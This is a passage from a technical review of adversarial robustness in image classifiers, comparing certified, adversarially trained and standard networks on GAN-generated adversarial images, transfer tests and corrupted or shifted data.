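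The success rate of an ordinary attack is normally the share of attacked images that the network gets wrong, so it makes little sense to match it to a label validity. The 83.5% still shows that the network's robustness barely extends beyond the radius used in training. Wong and Kolter measured an error of 4.11% under attack at radius 0.1, but doubling the permitted change made the network fail on most digits.

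Song and colleagues then showed people pairs of images, one adversarial and one an unmodified digit from the dataset, and asked which was adversarial. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Network | Adversarial images | People identified them |
|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | Pixel changes up to 0.31 | 92.9% |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | Generated | 76.8% |
| Wong and Kolter | Pixel changes up to 0.2 | 87.6% |
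| Wong and Kolter | Generated | 78.2% |

In a similar test, people picked out 76% of the images that Dunn and colleagues had generated to fool Wong and Kolter's network. These images are harder to spot than large pixel changes, but people can still tell most of them from real digits.

A reviewer of the paper by Song and colleagues doubted that this comparison showed much. The large pixel changes mainly add grey to the plain background of an MNIST image, which is easy to notice even when the digit looks normal. The reviewer suggested using photographs such as those in CIFAR-10, where a busier background might hide the changes. The objection is reasonable, because the test measures whether people notice an alteration, while a classification error only requires that they still recognise the digit.

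### Adversarially trained networks

Song and colleagues also attacked three adversarially trained networks, which have no certificates. One was the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, another classified house numbers, and the third classified celebrities' faces by gender. For every combination of intended class and wrong answer, Song and colleagues produced 100 images and asked people to label them. They ran the search both with and without added pixel noise.

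| Images | Clean accuracy | Errors under ordinary attack | Label validity, no added noise | Label validity, added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| House numbers | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| Faces | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The ordinary attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on the other images. Its error rates and the label validity figures again have different denominators. Under this attack, the house-number network failed on nearly six times as many images as the MNIST network, yet the two have almost the same label validity without added noise. The table also can't be used to tell whether certified training protects better than adversarial training against a search, because the 85.2% and the 88.8% both describe images that had already fooled a network. The searches also differed. Each image had to produce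 a particular wrong answer from the adversarially trained networks, while any wrong answer counted for the certified ones.

Adversarial training can use images found by search instead of images with small pixel changes. Dunn and colleagues found that this quickly stopped Song and colleagues' method from working, but didn't stop Dunn and colleagues' own method, because its generator could adapt to the retrained classifier. In each round, they fine-tuned the original generator against the current classifier, added 80,000 of the generator's images to the training data and trained the classifier on all the data. After 30 rounds, more than 80% of the images from a newly fine-tuned generator could still fool the classifier.

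This 80% is a share of all the images the generator produced, unlike label validity. But any disagreement with the intended label counts as an error, and people did not check the labels in this experiment. Dunn and colleagues also used the attack loss in 40% of training steps here, compared with 10% in their main experiments, and this may have produced more images of the wrong digit.

### Searches with StyleGAN

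Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, searched for inputs using StyleGAN, a GAN that produces realistic photographs. Its style variables affect features such as pose and colour, and its noise variables affect fine details. The search changes either the style or the noise variables in small steps until a classifier gives a wrong answer, usually after 2 to 10 steps. Three people labelled each image, and the majority confirmed the intended label for 98.7% of the style-based images and 99.7% of the noise-based ones.

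Poursaeed and colleagues tested 400 images of each kind, showing cars or cats, on an ImageNet classifier protected by randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) had used this method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* to reach a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet for Euclidean changes below 0.5. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over the colour values of a 224 by 224 image would alter each value by only about a third of one step on the scale from 0 to 255.

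| Images given to the smoothed classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean | 63.1% |
| Noise-based search | 37.8% |
| Style-based search | 21.7% |

These figures are accuracies on all the images tested, so they measure how often the classifier failed. With 400 images, the sampling error is four to five percentage points either way, much less than the drop from 63.1%. Since people confirmed nearly all the labels, few of the errors can be due to the generator.

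The search probably targeted a classifier other than the smoothed one. Poursaeed and colleagues describe using an ordinary ImageNet network to make their images of cars and cats, and they stopped each search as soon as "the model" was fooled. If that model had been the smoothed classifier, its accuracy on the resulting images should have been close to zero. The experiment therefore seems to measure how often images that fool one network also fool another, and a search run directly against the smoothed classifier might lower its accuracy further.

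The noise-based search usually fooled the attacked network in fewer steps than the style-based search, but it did less damage to the smoothed classifier. Smoothing may explain the lesser damage, because the strong random noise it adds would hide small adversarial details but leave a change of pose or colour visible.

It is also unclear whether the clean images were photographs or unaltered StyleGAN output. If they were photographs, part of the drop could come from the switch to generated images rather than from the search.

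A later version of the work, *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), repeats these figures and adds a test on photographs of ten kinds of scene. A network adversarially trained on small pixel changes was 81.2% accurate on clean images and 56.7% accurate under a pixel attack, but only 6.3% accurate under the StyleGAN search. A network trained on StyleGAN-searched images reached 78.4% under that search and 39.4% under the pixel attack. Each network did better against the kind of attack it was trained on, although the StyleGAN training also gave some protection against pixel changes.

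### How common the failures are

A successful search proves that failures exist, but it does not show how common they are. Suppose a network misclassifies one in every million digits from an ordinary generator. Its accuracy on plain samples is 99.9999%, but a good search could still find 10,000 errors. The results against Wong and Kolter's network are therefore compatible with almost any accuracy on plain samples.

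Dunn and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that failures are much rarer without a search. Without fine-tuning, their generator produced misclassifications "vastly less frequently", though they give no rate. About a third of those were not real errors, given the label validity of 66%. Even the fine-tuned generators did not produce every kind of error, since the search found no image of an intended zero that the classifier labelled as a one within the time limit.

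Whether rare failures matter depends on the threat model, the set of inputs an attacker is assumed to be able to use. Song and colleagues give the example of an attacker who manufactures a new stop sign with an unusual font or size instead of putting stickers on an existing one. This attacker needs only one design that fools the classifier, even if very few possible designs would. A certificate around a photograph of an ordinary stop sign does not protect against this attack.

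The developers of the two certified digit classifiers did not promise this kind of protection. Raghunathan and colleagues describe a limit on pixel changes as a common proxy for changes that people cannot see. Wong and Kolter write that changes within such a limit are "by no means the only set of possible attacks", and mention rotated images and glasses made to fool face recognition.

Song and colleagues accept that their results do not mean the original defence is broken, because they consider a different threat model. One reviewer still found the comparison with certified defences "somewhat misleading" and wanted the paper to say more explicitly that it was not a fair evaluation. In 2019, Poursaeed and colleagues claimed to "break" a certified defence, but none of their results shows a false certificate. They also acknowledge that it is unclear how to define a provable defence against unrestricted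 inputs.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that would test for such failures without limiting pixel changes. Attackers may submit any unambiguous image of a bird or a bicycle, and they succeed if the classifier confidently gives the wrong answer. Many of the digits from Song and colleagues might be too ambiguous for a similar contest, since all five people agreed on the label for only about half of them.

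Song and colleagues attribute both small adversarial changes and the images found by their own search to covariate shift, where the inputs come from a different source than the training data. Ordinary training does not guarantee accuracy after such a shift.

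## The same generated inputs given to certified, adversarially trained and standard networks

If researchers search for images that a network misclassifies, its accuracy on the images they find is zero, however accurate it is on others. To compare networks, they generate images that one network misclassifies and test other networks on them. The other networks often misclassify these images too, which is called transfer.

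Song and colleagues (2018) and Dunn and colleagues (2019) both included certified networks in transfer tests on handwritten digits. In both studies, standard networks mostly made fewer errors than certified ones, but it is less clear that certified training was the reason.

### Digits made to fool an adversarially trained network

Song and colleagues reused the images from their search against the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. They kept only the images whose intended label people had confirmed, about 7,650 without added noise and about as many with noise of up to 0.3 per pixel.

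They gave these images to five other networks. One had the same design as the attacked network but standard training. Two were ResNets, a much deeper design with about 60 layers, one with standard training and one with adversarial training. The last two were certified networks, one from Wong and Kolter and one from Raghunathan and colleagues. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Network | Training | Clean | Searched images, no added noise | Searched images, added noise |
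|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' design | Standard | 99.5 | 95.1 | 78.3 |
| ResNet | Standard | 99.3 | 92.7 | 73.8 |
| ResNet | Adversarial | 99.4 | 93.7 | 84.9 |
| Wong and Kolter | Certified | 98.2 | 84.3 | 63.0 |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | Certified | 95.8 | 77.1 | 78.1 |
| Mądry and colleagues (attacked) | Adversarial | 98.4 | 0 | 0 |

Without added noise, all three uncertified networks were at least 8.4 percentage points more accurate than either certified one. This gap is too large to be sampling error, which is at most about one point for each figure, and wrong labels can't explain it because people had checked every image.

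But clean accuracy predicts this result just as well, because the five networks rank in the same order on the searched images as on the ordinary test set. The certified networks lost more accuracy (13.9 and 18.7 percentage points, against 4.4 to 6.6 for the others), but their errors rose by a smaller factor. The increase was about tenfold for the uncertified networks, less than ninefold for Wong and Kolter's, and between five- and sixfold for Raghunathan and colleagues'.

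Choosing between these two ways of counting requires knowing how well an uncertified network with a clean accuracy of 98.2% or 95.8% does on the same images, which is the baseline for effective robustness. The three uncertified networks can't provide this baseline because their clean accuracies are within 0.2 points of one another.

The networks also differ in design. Raghunathan and colleagues' network has one hidden layer, while Wong and Kolter's has four layers in total. A less capable design could lower accuracy on both clean and searched images, whatever the training method.

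The images may also have been unfair to certified networks, because they came from a search against an adversarially trained network and networks trained for robustness might share weaknesses. The adversarially trained ResNet gives a partial check on this. It was one point more accurate than the standard ResNet, so that type of robust training did not make the images harder. Sharing a design with the attacked network did no visible harm either, since the standard network with that design had the highest accuracy.

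### What added noise changes

With added noise, the adversarially trained ResNet comes first. The network of Raghunathan and colleagues moves from last place to third, where it scores almost the same as one standard network and four points higher than the other. Wong and Kolter's network is now last by more than ten points.

Noise of up to 0.3 can reach three times the radius covered by either certified network's certificates, so they do not guarantee robustness to it. Outside that radius, the network with far fewer certificates was more robust, as it was under the direct pixel attacks described earlier.

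The two ResNets give the cleanest comparison in the table because they differ only in training. Adversarial training improved the result by one point without added noise and by 11 points with it. For other datasets, Song and colleagues trained their ResNets on pixel changes of up to 16/255, or about 0.06. If they did the same for digits, the training helped against noise several times larger than any used in training. It seems to help mostly against pixel noise, though, and not against unusual handwriting.

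### Six networks tested on one another's images

Dunn and colleagues ran a larger experiment in 2019, but no human checked the labels. They tuned a generator against each of six networks in turn and made about 20,000 misclassified images per network. They then recorded how often each of the other five networks also disagreed with the intended label.

Five of the six networks are certified. One is Wong and Kolter's, and the other four use the training method described in *MixTrain* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2018). MixTrain minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and a proven bound on the worst-case loss. To save time, it computes the bound for only a small random sample of the training images. After each pass through the data, it changes the bound's weight by 0.05, raising it if accuracy is above a target and lowering it otherwise.

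The sixth network is an ordinary one with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 32 neurons. Dunn and colleagues describe it as fully connected in one place and convolutional in another, and they do not give its clean accuracy. (In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every output of the layer before. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter across the whole image.)

| Network | Layers | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
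|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter | 2 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 0.1 | 98.2 | 94.2 |
| MixTrain A | 2 convolutional, 1 fully connected | 0.1 | 99.5 | 97.1 |
| MixTrain B | Same as A | 0.3 | 94.0 | 60.1 |
| MixTrain C | 4 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 0.1 | 99.5 | 95.2 |
| MixTrain D | Same as C | 0.3 | 96.6 | 58.4 |

Dunn and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 96.4% for MixTrain C. Wang and colleagues report that figure for another network, which had the same design but was trained with a competing method and had a clean accuracy of 99.2%. Either Dunn and colleagues copied the wrong line or they tested the other network. The difference is too small to affect what follows.

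The next table shows the percentage of images on which each network disagreed with the intended label. Each row is a set of images, and each column is a network.

| Images made to fool | Wong and Kolter | A | B | C | D | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter | – | 20.2 | 18.4 | 9.0 | 60.7 | 16.8 |
| MixTrain A | 19.5 | – | 14.1 | 13.3 | 55.2 | 4.7 |
| MixTrain B | 5.2 | 4.8 | – | 1.6 | 57.8 | 2.6 |
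| MixTrain C | 25.8 | 47.6 | 13.9 | – | 67.8 | 12.1 |
| MixTrain D | 5.9 | 7.3 | 9.4 | 4.3 | – | 1.7 |
| Ordinary | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 48.0 | – |

Averaging each column and comparing the averages would be misleading, because each column leaves out a different set of images and some sets are much harder than others. A fairer method is to compare two networks only on images made to fool neither of them. For Wong and Kolter's network and the ordinary one, these are the four MixTrain sets. Wong and Kolter's network has error rates of 19.5%, 5.2%, 25.8% and 5.9% on them, an average of 14.1%. The ordinary network has 4.7%, 2.6%, 12.1% and 1.7%, an average of 5.3%. The same calculation for the other certified networks gives:

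| Certified network | Its average error | Ordinary network's average error on the same images |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter | 14.1 | 5.3 |
| MixTrain A | 20.0 | 8.3 |
| MixTrain B | 14.0 | 8.8 |
| MixTrain C | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| MixTrain D | 60.4 | 9.1 |

The ordinary network has the lower average error rate in every pair. It also has the lower error rate in 18 of the 20 comparisons behind these averages, and both exceptions involve MixTrain C. Its lead over C disappears if the images made to fool D are excluded, since both networks then average 8.0%.

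D disagreed with the intended label on roughly half or more of the images in every set, including 48.0% of those made to fool the ordinary network. The other certified networks got almost all of those images right. D's clean accuracy of 96.6% doesn't explain this, and B has lower clean accuracy and the same radius without the problem. D probably fails on some common feature of the generator's output, regardless of which network the generator is tuned to fool. A generator tuned to fool D would then need to change very little, which is consistent with its images rarely fooling any other network. The 60.4% is therefore weak evidence about certified training in general.

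### How the choice of attacked network affects the result

Every image in the pairwise comparison came from a generator tuned against a certified network. If certified networks tend to make the same mistakes, these images are harder for them than for the ordinary network, which biases the comparison against them.

The images made to fool the ordinary network suggest that this matters. Four of the five certified networks misclassified only 1.3% to 2.7% of them. One can compare these figures with the ordinary network's errors in the opposite direction:

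| Certified network | Its errors on images made to fool the ordinary network | Ordinary network's errors on images made to fool it |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter | 2.7 | 16.8 |
| MixTrain A | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| MixTrain B | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| MixTrain C | 1.3 | 12.1 |
| MixTrain D | 48.0 | 1.7 |

Counted this way, the certified network does better in three pairs, ties in one and does worse only for D, so the same experiment seems to support opposite conclusions.

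However, the exchange is also biased, because the two networks in each pair receive different images. A small detail may fool a standard network without affecting others, while fooling a certified network may take a larger, more visible change that makes the digit harder for every network to classify. If so, the standard network received the harder images in most of these pairs. The pairwise comparison avoids this problem by giving both networks the same images, but it can't rule out shared mistakes among certified networks.

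Images made to fool a second standard network would help with both problems. One could test the first standard network and the certified networks on them. The attacked network would closely resemble only the first standard network, so any bias would be against that network and could not explain why the certified networks did worse, if they still did. Dunn and colleagues had only one standard network, so they could not run this test. The images of Song and colleagues come closest to it, because they came from a search against a network without certificates. The certified networks still did worse on those images when there was no added noise.

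The low error rates also show that some of the images are easy. B misclassifies 6.0% of real test digits but only 2.6% of the images made to fool the ordinary network. Many of those images must be fairly typical digits with some peculiarity that affects only the ordinary network, so an accuracy of 97% or more on them is not very impressive.

### Labels that nobody checked

In the label checks described earlier, people confirmed 80% of the labels on images made to fool Wong and Kolter's network and 90% on those made to fool the ordinary one. If the 80% rate also holds for the 20,000 images in the transfer test that were made to fool Wong and Kolter's network, about 4,000 of them have the wrong label.

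A label error rate of 20% is enough to make that row of the table almost uninformative. The ordinary network disagreed with 16.8% of the labels, B with 18.4% and C with 9.0%, and wrong labels could account for all of those disagreements. Network A disagreed with 20.2%, so it must have misclassified at least 0.2% of the images. Only D must have misclassified many of them, at least 40.7%.

Some of the other rows are more informative because the networks' predictions limit how many labels can be badly wrong. If an image clearly shows a digit other than the intended one, a competent network will usually predict the digit shown. The ordinary network predicted the intended label for 98.3% of the images made to fool D, so very few of those images can clearly show another digit. The other certified networks' predictions differed from the intended label on 4.3% to 9.4% of the same images, so most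 of those differences cannot be due to clear labelling mistakes.

A similar argument applies to the images made to fool B. C disagreed with 1.6% of their labels, the ordinary network with 2.6%, A with 4.8% and Wong and Kolter's network with 5.2%. Wrong labels therefore do not explain the ordinary network's lead over A and Wong and Kolter's network.

People rejected 10% of the labels on images made to fool the ordinary network, but C disagreed with only 1.3% of the labels on such images. So C probably reads many digits as intended when people do not. Some of the human judgements may be careless, since Dunn and colleagues counted individual answers here rather than majority votes. But if people can't agree on a digit, the correct label is unclear, and a difference of a few points between two networks may reflect how they read ambiguous digits.

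### Certified accuracy and the ranking of certified networks

The table also allows comparisons among the certified networks. If certified accuracy predicted accuracy on generated images, networks with more certificates should make fewer errors on those images, at least when they are certified at the same radius.

A and C have the same training method, radius and clean accuracy (99.5%). A has the higher certified accuracy, 97.1% against 95.2%, but it makes about twice as many errors on the four sets that were not made to fool either network, averaging 8.7% against about 4% for C. C has about two million weights, 12 times as many as A, and this may affect the error rates more than the two-point difference in certified accuracy.

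Wong and Kolter's network has the lowest certified accuracy of the three at radius 0.1, but it does not come last either. On the images that were not made to fool it or A, it averages 9.9% and A averages 15.6%.

That average depends heavily on one figure, A's 47.6% on images made to fool C. Without that set, Wong and Kolter's network averages 4.6% and A averages 4.9%. That set also accounts for the gap between A and B, which share a design but have different radii. On their four common sets, A averages 19.4% and B 11.1%, even though B's clean accuracy is 5.5 points lower. Without the images made to fool C, A averages 10.0% and B 10.1%.

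With 20,000 images in each set, the usual sampling error is less than one percentage point, but that figure assumes the images are independent, and these are not. Dunn and colleagues accepted any wrong answer as the generator's target, so it may have produced thousands of variations on a few kinds of mistake. If A shares one of C's mistakes, its error rate on that set could be very high for a reason that wouldn't recur with another generator. Dunn and colleagues conclude from the wide spread of the results that transfer may depend more on the networks involved than on their method of generating images.

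Five certified networks with such uneven error rates are not enough to establish or rule out a correlation. They do show that a small advantage in certified accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between two networks for use on generated inputs.

### Coarse and fine changes to photographs

The transfer tests group all searched images together, but a network might handle unusual textures well and unusual shapes badly. In 2020, Dunn and colleagues tested this on ImageNet using their method of altering the inner layers of BigGAN, where early layers control coarse features and late layers control fine details.

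The comparison includes two standard classifiers and two adversarially trained ones. Three of the four share the ResNet50 architecture, so differences among those three should come mainly from training. The table shows the average size of the change the search needed to fool each classifier, so a larger number means a more robust classifier.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | First six layers (coarse) | Middle six layers | Last six layers (fine) | All layers |
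|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, standard | 76.15% | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| EfficientNet-B4, standard | 85.16% | 97 | 22 | 24 | 36 |
| ResNet50, adversarial (Euclidean norm) | 57.90% | 33 | 21 | 141 | 36 |
| ResNet50, adversarial (maximum norm) | 55.45% | 29 | 22 | 102 | 35 |

The sizes of changes can be compared only within a column, because equal changes to different layers do not alter the image equally. After adversarial training, fooling the ResNet50 networks took changes 14 to 19 times larger for fine details, but only about a third as large for coarse features.

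Dunn and colleagues suggest that standard classifiers rely mainly on fine details such as texture. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore details that small pixel changes can alter, so it has to rely more on coarse features. Coarse features can also be unreliable, for example when a classifier uses the colour of the background to recognise an object.

The abstract calls adversarial training "counterproductive" against coarse changes, and it was for these networks. But when the search could alter all the layers at once, fooling the adversarially trained ResNet50 networks took a change more than eight times as large as fooling the standard one. The disadvantage appears only when the search cannot change fine details. Adversarial training also isn't the only way to make a network more robust. EfficientNet-B4 was trained without it, yet it matches the two adversarially trained networks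 in the middle layers and over all layers, and is about three times harder to fool with coarse changes.

These sizes are not error rates. Each test began with a generated image that the classifier labelled correctly, so the 18 to 21 points of clean accuracy that the ResNet50 networks lost through adversarial training do not directly affect the comparison. The search made new images for each classifier, so this is not a transfer test.

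Dunn and colleagues repeated the experiment on MNIST with a standard network (over 99% clean accuracy) and an adversarially trained one (98%). Adversarial training again helped against fine changes, but the two networks were almost equally robust to coarse changes. Dunn and colleagues attribute the difference from ImageNet to the digits being simple, which leaves little distance between the coarsest and finest features. Song and colleagues similarly found that adversarial training made almost no difference for their two ResNets without pixel noise.

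### Transferring coarse changes

In 2021 the group ran a follow-up transfer test on ImageNet. They made coarse changes to images that caused one of the standard classifiers to give a chosen wrong answer with high confidence, then gave the changed images to the two adversarially trained ResNet50 networks. For comparison, they did the same with small pixel changes. The figures are accuracies in percent.

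| Images made to fool | Type of change | Adversarial ResNet50 (Euclidean norm) | Adversarial ResNet50 (maximum norm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | Pixels | 56 | 53 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | Coarse features | 27 | 24 |
| ResNet50 | Pixels | 36 | 32 |
| ResNet50 | Coarse features | 25 | 22 |

The adversarially trained networks stayed within three points of their clean accuracy when given pixel changes made to fool EfficientNet-B4, but coarse changes made to fool the same classifier reduced their accuracy by more than half. The group concluded that the two kinds of change expose different faults, and that training against one kind does not fix the faults exposed by the other.

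Wrong labels account for some of the drop but not most of it. In the group's earlier experiments, people judged that about 80% of altered images kept their class. If the other 20% all counted as errors, an accuracy of 27% would become about 34% on the correctly labelled images, still far below the clean accuracy of 58%. The generator may also have contributed to the drop, but the results don't include these networks' accuracy on unaltered BigGAN images.

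The test can't show whether adversarial training made the network more vulnerable to coarse changes, because no other standard classifier received the same images, and one might have had equally low accuracy. Neither the 2020 nor the 2021 experiment included a certified network. Certified training also makes a network ignore small pixel changes, so it might shift the network towards coarse features in the same way, but the ImageNet results do not test this.

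### Newer networks and generators

Nobody seems to have repeated the transfer tests with the certified networks of 2025 and 2026. Papers on certified training generally measure other things. Melis and colleagues, for example, report clean accuracy, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, all on the standard validation images of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The closest recent work is *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that verifies MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks against changes made by a generative model. It finds that robust training tends to produce more such certificates, but it does not test one network on images made to fool another.

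The old results may not carry over to newer networks. In the test by Song and colleagues, accuracy on generated digits without added noise tracked clean accuracy, and the certified networks were 1.1 to 3.7 points behind the uncertified ones on clean digits. The AD-CERT network for radius 0.1 has a clean accuracy of 99.25%, a quarter of a point below a standard network of the same design. If lower clean accuracy was the main reason for the gap on generated digits, most of that gap should have disappeared, but it should remain if certified training itself makes networks worse at classifying unusual digits.

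A repeat study could also avoid many of the earlier problems. Training one network design in all three ways, as Mao and colleagues have done, would remove the differences in size and layout. Researchers could generate images to fool several networks of each type, then compare any two networks only on images made to fool neither. Labels would still need checking, but better generators could make this easier for photographs. *CNS-Bench* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion to produce ImageNet-style pictures and filters out those that don't show their intended class. In a user study, only about 1% of the remaining images did not show the intended class. However, those images did not come from a search for inputs that fool a classifier, and such a search would probably produce more images whose class is in doubt.

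## Accuracy on plain samples and corrupted images

Plain samples and scripted corruptions, unlike searched inputs, are the same for every network. Clean accuracy is usually the best predictor researchers have found of accuracy on such inputs. However, few of their experiments include certified networks, and nobody seems to have measured how accurately networks trained for certificates classify plain samples from a generative model.

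### Plain samples from a GAN

Zhang, Gupta and colleagues tested whether generated images can replace a test set in *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (2021). They trained a conditional GAN on only the classifier's training images, then drew at least as many labelled samples as there were training images. They took the classifier's accuracy on these samples as their prediction of its test accuracy.

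One study used a single BigGAN for each dataset and classifiers of many designs, from small mobile networks to deep ResNets. Accuracy on the generated samples, used without adjustment as the prediction of test accuracy, explained 80% of the variation in test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 92% on Tiny ImageNet. The rank correlations (Kendall's τ) were 0.851 and 0.803, so the classifier that did better on the samples also did better on the test set in about 93% of pairs on CIFAR-10 and 90% on Tiny ImageNet.

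The method also worked on 756 networks from an older benchmark, where the unadjusted prediction explained between 93% and 99.5% of the variation. In a competition to predict the gap between training and test accuracy, it outscored all of the top three teams on four of the six tasks that Zhang and colleagues attempted. They left out two other tasks because those had too few images and too uneven class sizes for a standard GAN to train well.

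The relation also holds in the other direction. If accuracy on the samples is close to test accuracy, then clean accuracy predicts accuracy on plain samples well, at least for a good GAN trained on the same images as the classifier.

No human checked the labels in these experiments. Many wrong labels should have made accuracy on the samples clearly lower than test accuracy. The two were close, which suggests that wrong labels were rare, or that the other samples were easier than real photographs and roughly offset the effect of the wrong labels.

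Zhang and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the match. For each class, they compared sets of images using the numbers that a classifier computes just before its final layer. In classifiers that had learned their training images almost perfectly, the generated images were closer to the test images than the training images were. The generated digits that Dunn and colleagues measured, however, were far from every training image when compared by pixels. A network may therefore process a generated image much like a real one even if the image lies outside every certified ball. Zhang and colleagues know of no theory that fully explains how GANs achieve this match even though they are known to produce less variety than their training data.

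In their experiments, half of the CIFAR-100 networks were trained on randomly cropped and flipped images, and the other half only on the originals. When the GAN's real training images were also cropped and flipped, accuracy on its samples no longer matched test accuracy for the networks trained only on originals, while the other networks were hardly affected. The mismatch disappeared when the GAN was trained on unaltered images. How a network is trained can thus change its accuracy on generated images relative to its clean accuracy. Certified training is a much bigger change than cropping and flipping, so certified networks may also show a mismatch.

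Zhang and colleagues report no results for certified networks, so applying their result to such networks is an inference. If it does apply, the AD-CERT networks should be less accurate than a standard network on plain samples by the same margin as on real test images, which is about a quarter of a percentage point on digits at radius 0.1 and 12 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

### Clean accuracy under other shifts

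Clean accuracy also predicts accuracy on images from many other new sources. For the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Miller and colleagues, it explained 99.1% of the variation in accuracy on photographs of the same classes taken from ImageNet, 99.0% on test photographs with artificial fog, but only 44% on those with random noise.

The type of noise greatly affected how much of the variation clean accuracy explained. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, but the random noise was independent from pixel to pixel. When Miller and colleagues added noise with the same correlations between pixels as real CIFAR-10 photographs, clean accuracy explained 93% of the variation.

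This fits a simple model that they analyse mathematically. Each of two classes is a round cloud of points in d dimensions. On the new source, the distance between the centres changes by a factor α and the spread of each cloud by a factor γ, and the centres also move in a random direction. For a linear classifier that does not depend on this direction, they prove that

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}})$$

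where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. The error of the approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. If α/γ is 0.7, every classifier with a clean accuracy of 97.7% will have an accuracy of about 91.9% on the new source, however it was trained.

In many dimensions, the random direction hardly matters because its effects on the classifier's score mostly cancel, like the random pixel shifts in the earlier linear model example. If someone who knows the classifiers picks the direction, the effects can add up instead, and the relation may no longer hold. Clean accuracy should therefore predict accuracy on plain samples much better than accuracy on searched inputs.

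ImageNet-A contains only real photographs that a particular ResNet-50 misclassified. Miller and colleagues could not fit a single line relating networks' accuracy on ImageNet-A to their clean accuracy, so they fit separate lines for networks below and above that ResNet-50's clean accuracy.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, combined with features unrelated to the class, can make networks with higher clean accuracy do worse on data from a new source than networks with lower clean accuracy.

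### Robust accuracy as a predictor

In a much larger test, *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) evaluated 706 networks, most of them adversarially trained, on other collections of photographs and on 15 scripted corruptions. For most of these shifts, clean accuracy explained more than 90% of the variation in accuracy on the new images.

The exceptions included noise, fog, contrast and CIFAR10-R, which shows the CIFAR-10 classes in other styles. Fog is surprising because Miller and colleagues found it to be one of the most predictable shifts for their classifiers. When Li and colleagues removed the weaker networks, the relation became even looser on these shifts, so the networks that depart from it are mostly the stronger ones.

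Accuracy on images with Gaussian noise was easier to predict from accuracy on plain samples for adversarially trained networks than for standard ones. Li and colleagues report that the share of variation explained rose from almost zero to about 80%. The rise may be smaller, since Miller and colleagues report 44% for standard networks in their main comparison, and the two groups scale their axes differently.

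On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found no evident correlation between robust accuracy, measured under attack on the original test images, and ordinary accuracy on new images. On ImageNet, the correlation was weak. The table gives five of their CIFAR-10 networks as examples. Its last column averages accuracy over the new collections and the corruptions, and all figures are percentages.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy (8/255) | Accuracy on new images |
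|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck, designed for corrupted images | 96.5 | 1.0 | 83.5 |
| ResNet50, adversarial colour changes | 93.4 | 8.5 | 78.0 |
| Very large network, adversarial pixel changes | 93.2 | 70.7 | 76.0 |
| ResNet18, adversarial pixel changes | 83.4 | 49.4 | 64.6 |
| ResNet18, method for unforeseen attacks | 72.9 | 48.9 | 56.4 |

The second and third networks have almost the same clean accuracy. Their robust accuracies differ by 62 points, but their accuracies on new images differ by only two points. The two ResNet18 networks are equally robust, and the one with higher clean accuracy is eight points more accurate on new images.

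Li and colleagues measured empirical rather than certified robustness. For certifiably trained networks, the two usually differ by no more than about a percentage point on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so certified accuracy would probably not have predicted accuracy on new images any better. This conclusion is an inference from results on adversarially trained networks.

### Corruptions of digits and photographs

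Mao and colleagues tested the networks from their benchmark on corrupted images. The networks share one design but had standard, adversarial or certified training, and none was trained on corrupted images. The test images came from MNIST-C, which applies 15 corruptions to the MNIST test digits that leave the class recognisable, and CIFAR-10-C, which contains corrupted photographs.

For many corruptions of digit images, certified training gave a higher ratio of accuracy on corrupted images to clean accuracy than standard training did. The ratio often rose or fell by a large amount.

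- Certified training helped with "canny edges", which reduces a digit to its outline, and did better there than adversarial training.
- Adversarial training did better on digits with a stripe.
- Both did worse than standard training on digits with altered brightness.

Mao and colleagues write that brightness was the only corruption on which results did not improve over standard training. Elsewhere they write that certified training either greatly improves or significantly worsens results, depending on the corruption. Adversarial training is usually no better than standard training on the corruptions that certified training handles badly.

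On both digits and photographs, adversarial and certified training helped with local changes such as blur, noise and pixelation, but both did worse than standard training when the brightness or contrast of the whole image changed. Mao and colleagues attribute this to distance, because robust training mainly protects against changes that stay close to the original image, and global changes move it further away.

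Distance can't be the full explanation, because blur can also move an image far outside a certified ball in the maximum norm. A white pixel on the edge of a stroke can become mid-grey, a change of 0.5, which is more than the largest radius usually used on MNIST. Certificates on the original digits do not cover such images either, so any improvement must come from what the network learned in training.

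The results for different radii also suggest that larger certified balls were not the reason for the improvement. If they were, networks trained for radius 0.3 should have done clearly better on corrupted digits than networks trained for 0.1, but with a few exceptions the two did about equally well.

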